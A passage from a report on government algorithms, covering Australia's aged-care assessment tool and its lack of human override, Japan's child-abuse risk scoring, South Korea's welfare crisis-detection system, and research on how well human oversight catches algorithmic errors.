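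An algorithm then calculates the level of support in three layers, which internal papers describe in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), a freedom-of-information release:

1. It identifies what the person is able to do.
2. It takes account of how well the person's needs are already being met.
3. It adjusts for "compounding factors", which make one person's situation more complex than that of others with similar abilities and support.

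The third layer consists of regression equations, statistical formulas that weigh several factors together. The Aged Care Rules 2025 set out the first two layers in law but not these equations, so an applicant cannot reproduce the result from the law alone. The outcome is one of eight levels of ongoing support under the Support at Home program, a place in an entry-level program, or a finding that the person is ineligible. A separate algorithm assigns a priority category, which affects how long the person waits. According to the aged-care news site HelloCare (2025), the department says the tool follows fixed rules and is not AI.

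Assessors can also type notes, but the algorithm does not use them. The notes help the assessor write a support plan once the funding level is known.

A second person, the assessment delegate, makes the legal decision. My Aged Care's *Assessor Portal User Guide 10* (2026), the government's instructions for delegates, requires them to read the whole record first. The software also stops clinical delegates from deciding cases they assessed themselves. This amounts to a full review of every case, but the delegate has no authority over the most important output. At the hearing, Senator David Pocock asked what delegates were for if they could not change the result. Julia Atkinson, a department official, answered that they check whether assessors have filled in the tool as they were trained to.

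Officials could not tell the senators how often delegates had challenged a result. If delegates could change levels and record their reasons, the department would learn where experienced people disagree with the algorithm. Japan's health ministry used such disagreements to find dementia cases that its program underrated.

### When assessors lost the power to overrule

Guidance from May 2025 let assessors accept or adjust the algorithm's result, according to HelloCare. The department replaced its earlier guide with a new manual in October. On 31 October, the day before Support at Home began, it issued an update that let assessors override the result only to recommend a short-term program, such as restorative or end-of-life care, or a place in residential care. They could no longer move somebody from level 3 of ongoing home support to level 4, for example.

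Talking points that officials prepared for calls to the assessment organisations that day attributed the limit to section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules, which sets the criteria for each level and does not allow a different level. The limit had no exception for First Nations applicants, but assessors were to consider culturally appropriate tests for them. The override button stayed in the software, and the department planned to monitor who used it.

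Officials told the Senate hearing that the government made this decision while preparing the 2024–25 budget, which came out in May 2024. If so, the May 2025 guidance promised assessors a power that the government had decided to remove a year earlier.

### The case for consistency

The department's main argument was fairness between applicants. Greg Pugh, the official in charge of home support, told the hearing that people with similar needs used to receive very different amounts of help depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, assessors approved 20–25% of the old home care packages at level four, the highest, but as many as 60% in some parts of the country. He also said that some people had received more than they needed and that unspent package money had reached $4 billion. Regional differences in health could hardly explain such a wide gap in approvals, so discretion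 had caused a real problem.

Removing assessors' power to change a level was still a drastic remedy. The department could have required written reasons for each change, compared override rates between organisations and examined the unusual ones. It already planned to collect most of the information this required.

On 4 June, Sam Rae, the aged care minister, also defended the new system as more efficient in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (2026). Speed mattered because the Australian National Audit Office found that about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025 and that the average wait was 53.5 days. But the algorithm replaces only the last step of the assessor's work. Somebody still has to conduct the interview and a delegate still has to read the record, so the ban on overrides probably saves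 only the time it would take to question the algorithm's level and justify a different one.

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing had not shown that the algorithm could do without human correction. It built the algorithm on 22,002 assessments from a three-month trial that began in April 2023. In a review released by the department, the consultancy Taylor Fry mainly considered whether these data could support a system that ran alongside funding decisions without determining them. Taylor Fry thought it prudent to run such a system for a period before using it to determine funding. Its review did not cover whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker.

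The reviewers also found gaps in the data. Fewer than 3% of participants had completed the questionnaires on incontinence and depression, probably because most did not meet the criteria, and very few took the cognition tests in the first half of the trial. No outside expert had audited the algorithm's actual results, according to the Busselton-Dunsborough Times' report on a June 2026 Senate session, *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies*.

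### Complaints from applicants and assessors

HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026) reports that the tool classed people in their nineties as able to wait a year for care. A 91-year-old man in Melbourne died during a ten-month wait. Some assessors resigned because they believed the decisions were harmful, and the Australian and New Zealand Society for Geriatric Medicine called the tool "unsafe". Lynda Henderson, who represented older people's advocates in the group that helped design the tool, said the group had meant assessors' notes and adjustments to count.

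Ageing Australia, the providers' association, had collected more than 150 examples of wrong outcomes, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. Providers have a financial interest in higher funding levels, but the geriatricians' society and the assessors who resigned do not share it.

The priority algorithm did particularly badly with motor neurone disease, repeatedly failing to treat cases as urgent even though the disease progresses quickly and is always fatal. Average life expectancy is 27 months from diagnosis, according to MND Australia's *Response to Minister Rae's comments on Aged Care assessment system* (2026). On 3 June 2026 the government announced a separate priority pathway for people with the disease. This helps people with one well-known diagnosis and an organised patient group, but those with rarer conditions may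 have to wait until somebody notices that the algorithm is failing them too.

The department has attributed wrong results to what assessors enter. That will explain some of them, but a commentary in Aged Care Insite points out that each of the 11 clinical instruments also has its own error rate, and that the errors compound when the tool combines them. If each instrument had a 5% chance of a wrong reading (an invented figure) and the errors were independent, someone who took all 11 would have a 43% chance of at least one wrong reading. Most applicants take fewer, and one wrong reading need not change the level, but when it does, the assessor who has just met the person is well placed to notice.

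### Applicants now have to find the errors

An applicant who disagrees with their assigned level can ask the department in writing for a review within 28 days of the notice. The answer can take up to 90 days, according to HelloCare. Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* reports 989 review requests since November 2025, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25 under the old system. By early June 2026 the department had finalised 606 of the 989.

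| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Decision affirmed | 92 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Outcome not given | 65 |
| All finalised requests | 606 |

Reviewers changed the decision in 22% of finalised requests, or in 59% of those where they either affirmed or changed it. The figures given at the earlier Senate hearing were 24 changes in 181 finalised reviews. These figures don't measure the tool's error rate, because people with a wrong result are more likely to ask for a review, and some requests may concern other parts of the decision.

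Requests are also few compared with assessments. Assessors completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. At that pace, they would have completed about 117,000 between November and early June, so fewer than 1% led to a request. If 5% of those assessments were wrong, again an invented figure, there would have been nearly 6,000 errors, and the 132 changed decisions would equal about 2% of that total.

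Complaints will rarely reveal levels that are too high, as with Takayama's proposal for Japan, even though excessive funding was one of the department's reasons for limiting discretion. People whose level is too low may not complain either, unless they are well enough to do so or have a relative or advocate to help them.

Any time the ban saves at the first decision has to be weighed against the later work of reviews. An assessor who has spent three hours with someone could explain in a few minutes why the level looks wrong. In a review, the applicant's family has to make that case, and an official who has never met the applicant has to read the file from the beginning. The reviewer presumably applies the same legal criteria for each level, and so may have to look for a wrong answer in the assessment even when the fault is in the algorithm.

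### What changed in June 2026

Delegates could already request corrections to a decision within 42 days, but the software locked the assessor's answers once the assessment was final, according to The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*. Since 29 June 2026, a delegate who doubts the answers can send them back before ruling on any recommendation, with notes on what to reconsider. The assessor revises the answers and runs the algorithm again, and the delegate then sees both the old and new results. A delegate can send the answers back only once per assessment.

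| | From 1 November 2025 | From 29 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in a finished assessment | Locked | Assessor may revise them once, at the delegate's request |
| Level of ongoing home support | No override | No override |
| Short-term or residential care instead | Override allowed | Override allowed |

HelloCare reported that the assessor's manager would decide which of the two results was more appropriate. Neither the manager nor the delegate may choose a level the algorithm did not produce. My Aged Care tells delegates not to approve an assessment if someone has raised or lowered the ongoing level.

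The change helps with slips and omissions, which a delegate can now have corrected in days without the applicant having to appeal. It doesn't help a person whose answers are all correct but whose level is still wrong. Kathy Eagar, a professor and prominent critic of the tool, called it a "potential workaround that creates extra inefficiencies". The change also gives assessors a reason to distort the answers, since changing them is the only way to reach a level they consider right. This would help the applicant but make the data the department needs to improve the algorithm less reliable.

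### The Senate, the Ombudsman and the route planned for 2027

By 2 July 2026, the Senate had passed an opposition bill to restore the override, despite the governing Labor party voting against it (Egan, 2026, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*). The bill would let qualified assessors change the tool's result, require decision notices to explain how the tool was used, and give everyone assessed since November 2025 a right to reassessment if they believe their result was wrong. The bill still had to pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority.

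In another interview on 2 July (*Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National*, 2026), Rae offered a narrower solution, an escalation route that would let the head of the department decide for the "small number of people" whose needs the tool does not capture. The government expects this route to open in January 2027.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, reported on 26 October that the department had administered the system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The Ombudsman also found that the department had failed to follow two recommendations from the royal commission on Robodebt, an automated scheme that raised unlawful debts against welfare recipients. The commission wanted agencies to explain automated decisions in plain language, let people ask for a review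 and publish the rules behind the results. It also wanted the government to assign a body to check such decisions regularly.

The Ombudsman said the tool was a "technological black box" unless the department disclosed more. A year earlier, a department official had written in an internal email that independent experts could examine the algorithm because it was not a black box. The two statements are compatible because people with access to the equations could check them, but the department had not published them. The department released information about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026, and the Ombudsman could not yet tell whether it was enough for outsiders to reproduce results.

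The Ombudsman recommended a law allowing delegates to substitute their own decision when the algorithm's result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department only noted the recommendation and pointed to its escalation route. A Senate committee called for a similar law in an interim report in November, according to *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026), which adds that an override would not fix the algorithm itself. The Inspector-General of Aged Care has also criticised the lack of an override, according to an opposition press release, *Coalition puts the care back into aged care* (Webster).

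The Ombudsman did not test whether the results were clinically correct or how often they were wrong. An independent review of both algorithms is due to report in the first half of 2027. If it finds that errors are rare, a few senior officials may be able to handle the escalated cases. If errors are common, those cases will form another queue, which assessors could shorten if they were allowed to change the assigned levels themselves.

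## Child protection in Japan: risk scores for overloaded caseworkers

Caseworkers who handle reports of child abuse in Japan can ignore an algorithm's result, unlike Australian assessors, who have to accept it. Mie, a prefecture in central Japan, has given its caseworkers risk scores since 2020. The national government developed a similar tool for the whole country, but postponed its release after a trial in which experienced staff doubted most of the scores.

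Both tools were meant for child guidance centres, which prefectures and some large cities run. The centres investigate reports from nurseries, schools, police and neighbours, and can take a child into temporary custody, normally for up to two months. A wrong decision can leave a child at risk of serious harm at home or separate a family unnecessarily.

### More reports and inexperienced staff

The centres handled 214,843 abuse cases in fiscal 2022 and took children into custody 29,860 times, or in about 14% of cases, according to Kishimoto and Kudo's history of both tools, *児童虐待評価AIをめぐる報道を振り返っておく* (2025). The caseload grew about twelvefold between 1999 and 2017, while the number of child welfare officers grew 2.6-fold, according to a 2019 announcement of the Mie tool by NEDO, the government agency that funded it. Abuse cases per officer therefore rose about 4.6-fold.

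The number of officers has grown, so the centres now mainly lack experienced staff. In December 2020 AiCAN surveyed all 220 centres for the health ministry, and 162 replied. About half of their staff had less than three years' experience, and the busiest centres tended to have the largest share of newcomers. AiCAN sells Mie's tool, so it had an interest in showing that such staff needed help. But the centres described the same problem in their written comments. Senior staff had too many urgent cases to train anyone, and one centre wrote that officials are transferred after about three years, just as they have got used to the work.

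The health ministry expected AI to help inexperienced staff most. Its slides *児童虐待におけるAIの活用等について* (2021) also list the gap between the AI's results and veterans' judgement as a problem. The staff expected to benefit most are also the least likely to recognise when a score is wrong.

### How Mie's tool produces a score

Mie began work on risk assessment after two babies died in 2012. One mother left a five-month-old boy in a hot car, and another struck a ten-month-old girl on the head. Reviews of the deaths called for more expertise in the child guidance centres. The prefecture commissioned Kota Takaoka, then a researcher at Chiba University, to help develop a checklist, which caseworkers have used since fiscal 2014. The prefecture's child guidance centre describes the checklist in *三重県におけるAIを活用した児童虐待支援システムの導入について*. Fifteen items prompt staff to consider custody, including injuries above the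 neck, suspected sexual abuse and losing contact with the parent or child. Mie also decided that staff should put a child's safety before a good relationship with the parents and accept that custody might later prove unnecessary.

By 2019 the checklist had produced about 6,000 records. Takaoka had moved to AIST, a national research institute, where a team used the records to build a tablet application called AiCAN. Takaoka founded the company of the same name in 2020. After a year's trial at two centres, Mie introduced the application at all its centres in July 2020.

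A caseworker enters basic facts about the child and answers the checklist. The software estimates, from past cases, how severe the abuse is and how likely it is to recur (AIST, 2021). It also shows similar past cases and how often the centres took those children into custody. According to NEDO's announcement, the software predicts how many days the case will take with a large set of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. For severity and recurrence, where staff need to see the reasons, the developers chose methods that are easier to explain. The severity estimate comes from a model that groups cases by patterns in the checklist answers. The recurrence estimate comes from a Bayesian network, a diagram of how some facts make others more or less likely.

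The official purpose was to make custody decisions sounder and faster, according to the Mie child guidance centre's 2019 request for information from suppliers. Caseworkers were to use the scores during an investigation as well as at the end. A simulation function shows how the risk would change if an unanswered item turned out to be true, so staff can check the most important items first. One child psychologist with ten years' experience praised the tool for this. The centre acknowledged that many "unknown" answers tend to raise the score, and that results sometimes differ from what experienced staff would expect. It planned to study the differences and train all staff to interpret the scores.

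In the trial's best example, the time from receiving a report to completing the first response and its paperwork fell from about 26 hours to 10. Much of that gain probably came from features unrelated to prediction, which let staff send photographs of injuries to their managers from the child's home, discuss them by chat and write records while travelling.

In some of their research, the developers trained a model to reproduce the centres' own decisions. In a study for the health ministry, Takaoka's team trained it on 6,924 records from Mie and tested it on another 1,731. The centres had taken the child into custody in 14% of the cases. A program that always recommended leaving the child at home would therefore have matched 86% of their decisions, so a high rate of agreement is not, by itself, much evidence that a model works well. Agreement also doesn't show that the centres' decisions were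 right. According to Kishimoto and Kudo, centres often want to take a child into custody but have no room. Mie's two custody facilities had 35 places between them. If a centre left a child at home because the facility was full, training on that record would make the model less likely to recommend custody for similar children.

### The death of a four-year-old girl in Tsu

On 26 May 2023 a four-year-old girl died in Tsu, the capital of Mie. Her mother was arrested a month later on suspicion of injury resulting in death. In February 2022, when the centre considered taking the girl into custody, the tool showed a custody rate of 39%. News coverage gave the impression that the centre had left her at home because of this score.

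A five-member committee appointed by the prefecture reconstructed the case in *三重県児童虐待死亡事例等検証委員会報告書* (2024). The mother had given birth at home without medical care and left the baby at a hospital in Kumamoto that accepts infants anonymously. She said she wanted to raise the child but could not afford to. The girl spent two years in infant homes before returning to her mother in March 2021, and the centre closed the case the same day. That autumn the girl arrived at nursery with a leg too painful to stand on. Her sister said a demon had done it, while her mother said the girl had fallen out of bed.

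| Date | What happened | What the centre did |
|---|---|---|
| 8 February 2022 | The nursery reported bruises on both cheeks and ears | Talked to the mother at her front door and left the girl at home |
| 18 February | The mother doubted that she should be raising the girl, and agreed to a home visit | Planned a visit with the city |
| March and April | The mother asked for a delay, and the caseworker was transferred | Let the visit lapse |
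| 9 August | The nursery, which had not seen the girl since early July, asked for a home visit | Did not visit |
| 1 December | The nursery asked again | Phoned the mother without reaching her, and later checked that an older sister was attending school |
| February 2023 | The nursery said the mother no longer reported absences | Checked on the older sister again |
| 17 May | The centre realised that it had not been able to see the girl for about ten months | Asked the city two days later to arrange a visit |
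| 25 May | An ambulance took the girl to hospital | |

The centre decided against custody in February 2022 because the bruises were slight and the mother seemed willing to accept guidance. The committee said staff should have visited the child first. Instead, they spoke to the mother, trusted her manner and did not inspect the bed and toy box, where the injuries were said to have happened. On the risk sheet, they ticked "no" for items they had not checked. The committee thought staff were too ready to believe that nothing was wrong because the mother had made a much better impression than her history led them to expect.

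The review committee found that the score had played almost no part in the decision, and login records showed no sign that the caseworker or any supervisor had looked at it on the day they decided. According to Kishimoto and Kudo, staff ran the analysis the day after the decision. The committee said results were normally available only on the following day, but AiCAN replied that its system displays them at once. Both may be true, because Mie ran the new system alongside an older one and staff had to synchronise the two every day.

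The girl's score of 39% meant that the centres had taken children into custody in 39% of past cases with similar answers. That was nearly three times the 14% rate for all cases in Takaoka's records, although the application may have used a somewhat different set of cases. The centre's director said the score had matched the experts' sense of the case at the time. A manager who had seen the average next to the score might have asked why this child was staying at home.

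The answers behind the score were also unreliable. Staff had recorded unchecked items as "no", although unknown items tend to raise the tool's risk estimate. If the software used those answers, the score was probably too low, though nobody appears to have recalculated it. Even an attentive reviewer could not have found the mistake from the percentage alone, and would have had to compare the risk sheet with what the caseworker had seen.

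The score then stayed the same for more than a year while the danger grew, because staff could not meet the family and entered nothing new. Yet the 2014 checklist listed two of the warning signs in this case, injuries above the neck and loss of contact. The girl had also gained almost no weight in about a year at nursery, but none of the organisations involved treated this as a sign of neglect.

The review committee put most of the blame on the people and offices that should have been following the case. The centre gave newly transferred caseworkers too little training and support. The girl went home at the end of the fiscal year, when staff were too busy to hold a handover meeting. The city left matters to the centre, and the centre relied on a contractor who visited nurseries but had no clear instructions on when to report concerns. The committee thought the neglect might have come to light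 if the caseworker had visited the girl in December 2022.

Kishimoto and Kudo argue that the early coverage made AI a scapegoat and distracted from human responsibility. The committee, which apparently had no AI specialist, recommended using the tool more, with better software and training. Mie's measures include checking the AI's risk assessment in every case. This may help, but it makes staff more dependent on a score whose accuracy is limited by the answers they enter.

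To address the missing visits more directly, Mie now requires monthly instead of quarterly checks for children who do not attend nursery or school, according to *再発防止策の実行について*, its summary of the new rules. Before the change, about 780 children living at home were due a check at least every three months, and about 240 at least once a month. Moving 100 children from quarterly to monthly checks adds 800 checks a year. Mie's centres handled 2,162 abuse cases in fiscal 2023, after a record 2,408 the year before, so the staff who must make the extra checks are already busy. The prefecture also revised its child protection ordinance in July 2025 and has drafted a plan for fiscal 2026 to 2029 that covers staff training and cooperation between agencies.

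### The national tool and its trial on 100 past cases

The national tool was a separate project, which AiCAN says it had no part in building. In March 2019 the government decided to speed up development of AI for judging urgent cases, and design work began in 2021 under the health ministry. The Children and Families Agency, created in 2023, took over the project. Kishimoto and Kudo put the cost at about 1 billion yen over several years, apparently including specifications, development and evaluation.

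The developers trained the tool on about 5,000 records of abuse. A caseworker would answer 91 questions on subjects such as injuries and the parents' attitude, and the tool would return scores from 0 to 100 for the need for custody and the risk of recurrence. Most questions recorded only whether something was present, so a small bruise and a large one could lead to the same answer. An agency official said the list also left out important signs such as weight loss, which the Tsu committee had also found neglected.

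In fiscal 2024, child guidance centres in ten local governments tried the nearly finished prototype on 100 past cases. Senior staff at each centre then gave their opinion of the custody scores.

| Opinion of senior staff | Cases |
|---|---|
| Score too low | 41 |
| Score too high | 13 |
| Range of scores too wide to be useful | 8 |
| No such doubt | 38 |

The first three groups add up to 62, the source of the widely reported "60%". Sakamaki (2025), in *Japan postpones deploying AI tool to detect child abuse*, wrote that the tool had been incorrect in about 60% of cases, but the trial did not establish that. The senior staff gave their impressions, and nobody compared the scores with what later happened to the children. In eight of the cases, the staff objected to the width of the range rather than to a wrong answer. The sample was also small. If the 100 cases were a random selection, the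 true share of doubtful scores could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 71%.

Still, senior staff thought scores too low three times as often as too high, which is worrying because a low score could persuade a newcomer to leave a child in danger. At a meeting in December 2024 the agency announced that it was postponing the release. It thought few centres would use the tool, and that it might lead to wrong decisions in matters of life and death. Newspapers reported in March 2025 that the agency had shelved the tool. Adding more questions was unrealistic because caseworkers would have to answer them all, so the agency now wants a tool that can read case notes. It has also funded software to transcribe and summarise interviews and phone calls, which would save time on records without scoring the child.

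The agency found the problem because it asked people with long experience. They could tell that a score of, say, 20 was too low for a particular child because they had dealt with similar families. Half of the staff in the 2020 survey had less than three years' experience, so the caseworkers the tool was meant to help would often have lacked that knowledge. If the agency had asked newcomers whether the same scores looked reasonable, it might have recorded far fewer doubts and released the tool.

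Even experienced staff are an imperfect standard. The 2020 survey found that only about a tenth of the centres that used risk sheets took steps to keep different officials' ratings consistent. Having two senior officials rate each file separately would show how often they disagree, but it would take more time from the staff the centres can least spare. Routine checking would also take their time. If a senior official spent ten minutes checking the score for each of the 214,843 cases of fiscal 2022, the work would take about 36,000 hours a year, much of it from the people who are supposed to be training newcomers.

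### What officials do with algorithmic advice

The Tsu case cannot show whether caseworkers trust scores too much, because the caseworkers there decided without looking at the score. Some evidence on that question comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where the staff who screen child-abuse calls see a risk score for each family. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines the decisions from that period. Call screeners were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, although they did not know about the fault. They had heard the caller and could look up the family's records, so they had other grounds for doubting a score.

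Dutch experiments also failed to find automation bias. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked participants to make decisions about school teachers' jobs. Some received a prediction from an algorithm and others an equivalent one from a human expert, and all had other evidence that pointed the opposite way. In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 participants, people followed the algorithm no more than the expert. A third, with 1,345 civil servants, had the same result.

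The experiments compared two kinds of adviser, so people may still rely too much on both. In the second experiment, participants were more likely to accept advice that matched a stereotype about the teacher's group, whoever had given it. The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities, partly with the help of an algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. The researchers suspect that the scandal had made them more careful. If so, officials' care depends partly on recent events and may fade.

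In other experiments, reported in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had participants judge whether defendants were guilty, with support from a supposed AI system. Incorrect support made their judgements less accurate, particularly when they saw it before forming their own opinion. Mie's results arrived the next day, so caseworkers happened to form their opinions first, which is the safer order. But that order only helps if someone later compares the result with the decision and can still change the decision.

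The longest record of officials accepting a computer's results comes from Poland. From 2014, job centres there interviewed unemployed people, and a computer used their answers to sort them into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. People in the third profile, who were judged furthest from finding work, could get very little. Clerks could change the profile but did so in only 0.58% of cases. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015), which reported the figure, attributes it to a lack of time, fear of having to justify a change to superiors, and a belief that the computer was objective. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme's legal basis in 2018, and the government abolished it the following year.

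Japan's care-need committees changed about 15% of computer results, roughly 25 times the rate for Polish clerks. The computer may usually have been right, and clerks who disagreed with it could have recorded an answer differently, but they can't have openly corrected more than 0.58% of results. In the first section's hypothetical office, which makes 400 errors in 20,000 decisions, that rate would mean 116 changes. Even if every change were right, 284 errors would remain.

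Allegheny's call screeners and Poland's clerks both had the power to disagree with the software, but the screeners also had information that the score did not include. The clerks had only a short interview, whose answers were already in the profile, and they had a reason to avoid trouble with their superiors. An overloaded caseworker who has not visited the home and relies on the same risk sheet as the software is in a position more like the clerks'.

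Recent studies give little reason to think that human oversight alone corrects AI errors. In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI advice (*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, 2025). They followed a discriminatory system as readily as a fair one. They were not public officials, but their task resembles the one governments give reviewers. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in an American court, where a judge saw a risk score for some defendants and not for others. The score did not make the judge's bail decisions more accurate, but letting the algorithm decide alone would have made them worse.

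Local officials may also use AI that their employer has not approved and so cannot oversee. *Fault Lines* (Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 17 people about AI in British public services, especially those for children with special educational needs. Participants described council staff secretly entering internal case notes into ChatGPT, and one spoke of more than a thousand users a month on a council's network. The sample is too small to show how common this is. But when a caseworker uses a public chatbot to save time, the supervisor receives a polished summary with no sign of how it was made.

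Ben Green, an American researcher on government algorithms, draws a more radical conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight and found that they assign people tasks that evidence suggests people do badly. Such policies can also make a faulty system seem acceptable and shift the blame for its errors from the agency that bought it to the official who uses it. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that its proposed oversight works, before a public body approves the plan.

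The Allegheny study counts against the broadest version of this argument, since overseers there avoided some of the tool's errors. But it fits Green's demand for evidence, because it shows that results depend on the setting. Japan's national trial met part of that demand. The agency tested the scores before release and stopped when they looked unsafe, but it did not test how caseworkers would use them. To find out, the agency could plant known errors in the scores and compare what share of them newcomers and veterans each catch. The difference would show how much oversight a centre loses when an experienced officer is transferred or retires.

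## Finding households in crisis in South Korea: more alerts than officials can follow up

In South Korea, a computer picks out people who may be in financial trouble and sends their names to local welfare offices. This creates work for officials, whereas caseworkers in Mie look up a risk score for a family they already know about. The South Korean system flagged about 115,000 people in 2015 and 1.37 million in 2025. Officials can conclude that someone on the list is managing well, but they first have to reach the person and find out.

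South Korea built the system because people usually have to apply for benefits, and some of those most in need never do. In February 2014 a mother and two daughters in Songpa, a district of Seoul, killed themselves after falling into poverty without receiving help. The national assembly then passed a law on finding such households, and the Ministry of Health and Welfare started the system in December 2015.

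### From 9.5 million people to 150,000 names

Kim Eun-ha's *국내 사회보장 영역에서 인공지능 기술 적용 현황과 함의* (2025) is the fullest account of how the system works. Kim heads the research centre of the Korea Social Security Information Service, the agency that runs the system. The agency collects records of power and water cuts, unpaid health insurance premiums, high medical bills, job loss and other signs of trouble. It now collects 47 kinds of information from 21 institutions, according to *Number of People Identified and Supported in Welfare Blind Spots Increases 44-Fold* (Park, 2026).

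The agency works in rounds, five of them planned for 2026. In a typical round:

1. It receives about 11 million records, some of them duplicates.
2. It removes people who have died or have no known address, which leaves about 9.5 million.
3. It groups these people into households and adds details such as their insurance premiums.
4. A machine-learning model picks out those at highest risk, about 150,000 people or 1.6% of the total.
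5. Local governments receive the names, and welfare teams in each town or neighbourhood phone or visit the people on their list.
6. The teams record what help each person received, and the agency uses these results to refine the model.

The model uses two methods that combine many decision trees. One is the type Mie's tool uses to predict how long a case will take, and the other builds trees separately and pools their results. Since 2019 the agency has used different models for people who live alone and for larger households. Local governments also look for particular combinations of signs. Asia Economy's *Gyeonggi-do Identified and Supported 20,756 Crisis Citizens Last Year Using Big Data* gives examples from the province around Seoul, such as old people behind on their electricity or phone bills and middle-aged people living alone who owe rent.

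These records miss some households in hardship. In many apartment blocks, residents pay for electricity through a collective management fee, so the power company has no record of which households are behind on payments. Gyeonggi surveyed its apartment blocks separately in 2020 for this reason, according to Asia Economy's *Gyeonggi-do Launches Initiative to Identify 'Apartment Crisis Households'*. Jeong Soon-dul, a professor of social welfare, estimated that the data also takes about two months to reach local offices. If a bill counts only once it is three months overdue, as some did in 2022, officials may not hear about a household until five months after it stopped paying.

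### More data after each death

The system used 16 kinds of data at first and 33 by 2021. The government widened the group of people the system could flag after a mother and daughter died in Jeungpyeong in 2018. After a mother and son who had fled North Korea died in 2019, the government required local governments to use the system for their own searches.

On 21 August 2022 a mother and two daughters were found dead in Suwon, south of Seoul. They had been in severe financial difficulty, and officials had already looked for them. According to *Reexamine the welfare information system*, a newspaper editorial from that month, a social worker found that the family was not living at the address on file and did not pursue the case. The city of Hwaseong then classed them as ineligible for welfare because it could not trace them. In the editorial's view, they would have qualified for 1.2 million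 won a month in emergency aid, plus help with medical and housing costs.

A clearer alert could hardly have prevented these deaths, since officials had visited but failed to find the family. In response, the government let officials trace people by mobile phone number and look for them where they actually live, not only where they are registered. But it also added data on illness, debt and employment, as Asia Economy's *No More "Se Monyeo Incident"* reports, and began looking for new groups such as young carers, reclusive young people and those at risk of dying alone, which gave the same teams more names to follow up.

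Local teams still have long lists of people to check. In a round that began in August 2026, they had eight weeks to check 160,000 people (ZDNet Korea, *금융 위기가구 등 복지사각지대 찾는다*, 2026). The next round covers about 190,000 (Shin Do-kyung, *복지부, 19만명 대상 복지사각지대 발굴…사금융 피해자 '긴급의뢰 체계' 가동*, 2026). Since 30 October, local governments have also received urgent referrals of people in debt to illegal lenders.

### The officials and their lists

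The table combines the ministry's results, as Kim and Park report them, with the number of flagged people per official on the visiting teams. The workload figures come from Asia Economy's *Field Officials Overburdened in 'Crisis Household Detection' to Prevent Welfare Blind Spots* and cover 2019 to 2022. "Any support" includes help from charities, and "public support" means only state benefits and services.

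| Year | People flagged | Any support | Public support | Flagged people per official |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 114,609 | 16.0% | 12.2% | – |
| 2016 | 208,653 | 22.4% | 14.7% | – |
| 2017 | 298,638 | 25.7% | 16.0% | – |
| 2018 | 366,755 | 36.4% | 17.8% | – |
| 2019 | 633,075 | 36.0% | 10.6% | 66.3 |
| 2020 | 1,098,134 | 40.3% | 11.7% | 94.1 |
| 2021 | 1,339,909 | 49.5% | 12.3% | 113.4 |
| 2022 | 1,208,086 | 50.2% | 13.2% | 95.3 |
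| 2023 | 1,388,689 | 49.4% | 9.5% | – |
| 2025 | 1.37 million | 63.9% | about 22% | – |

Dividing the number of people flagged by the number assigned to each official gives about 9,500 officials in 2019 and 12,700 in 2022. The teams grew by a third while their lists nearly doubled. If the teams had stayed at their 2022 size, each official would have had about 108 flagged people in 2025. So far the shortage comes from longer lists, whereas in Japan's small towns it comes from a loss of staff.

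However, South Korea's birth rate is among the lowest in the world, so local governments will have fewer young people to recruit while the number of old people living alone rises. Resignations would also take away local knowledge that replacements will not have. One official in Seoul explained that many poor households are hard to find because they live in subdivided houses with a street number but no unit numbers. An official who has worked in the neighbourhood for years may know which door to knock on.

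If each case took three hours of calls, visits and records, a figure made up for illustration, a hundred people a year would take an official about 300 hours, less than a fifth of a working year. But the teams have other duties, and the names arrive in batches. Another Seoul official described having to investigate 100 households within a month or two. The national average for 2022 was about 16 people per official in each of six rounds, so this official either had an unusually heavy load or meant the list of a whole team, which has four to eight members. Many of the people on the lists are day labourers who are out during office hours. Officials can leave a notice on the door, but many people don't want their neighbours to see it.

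Caseloads also vary widely by region. Officials in Jeju had 218 people each and those in Ulsan had 193, about twice the national figure. Yet in 2025 both places reported that roughly 75% or more of flagged people had received support, well above the national rate. The caseload figures are from a different year, and both places may have hired staff in between. Still, officials could reach a high support rate while spending very little time on each person, because the rate counts a food parcel the same as a monthly benefit.

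### What counts as support

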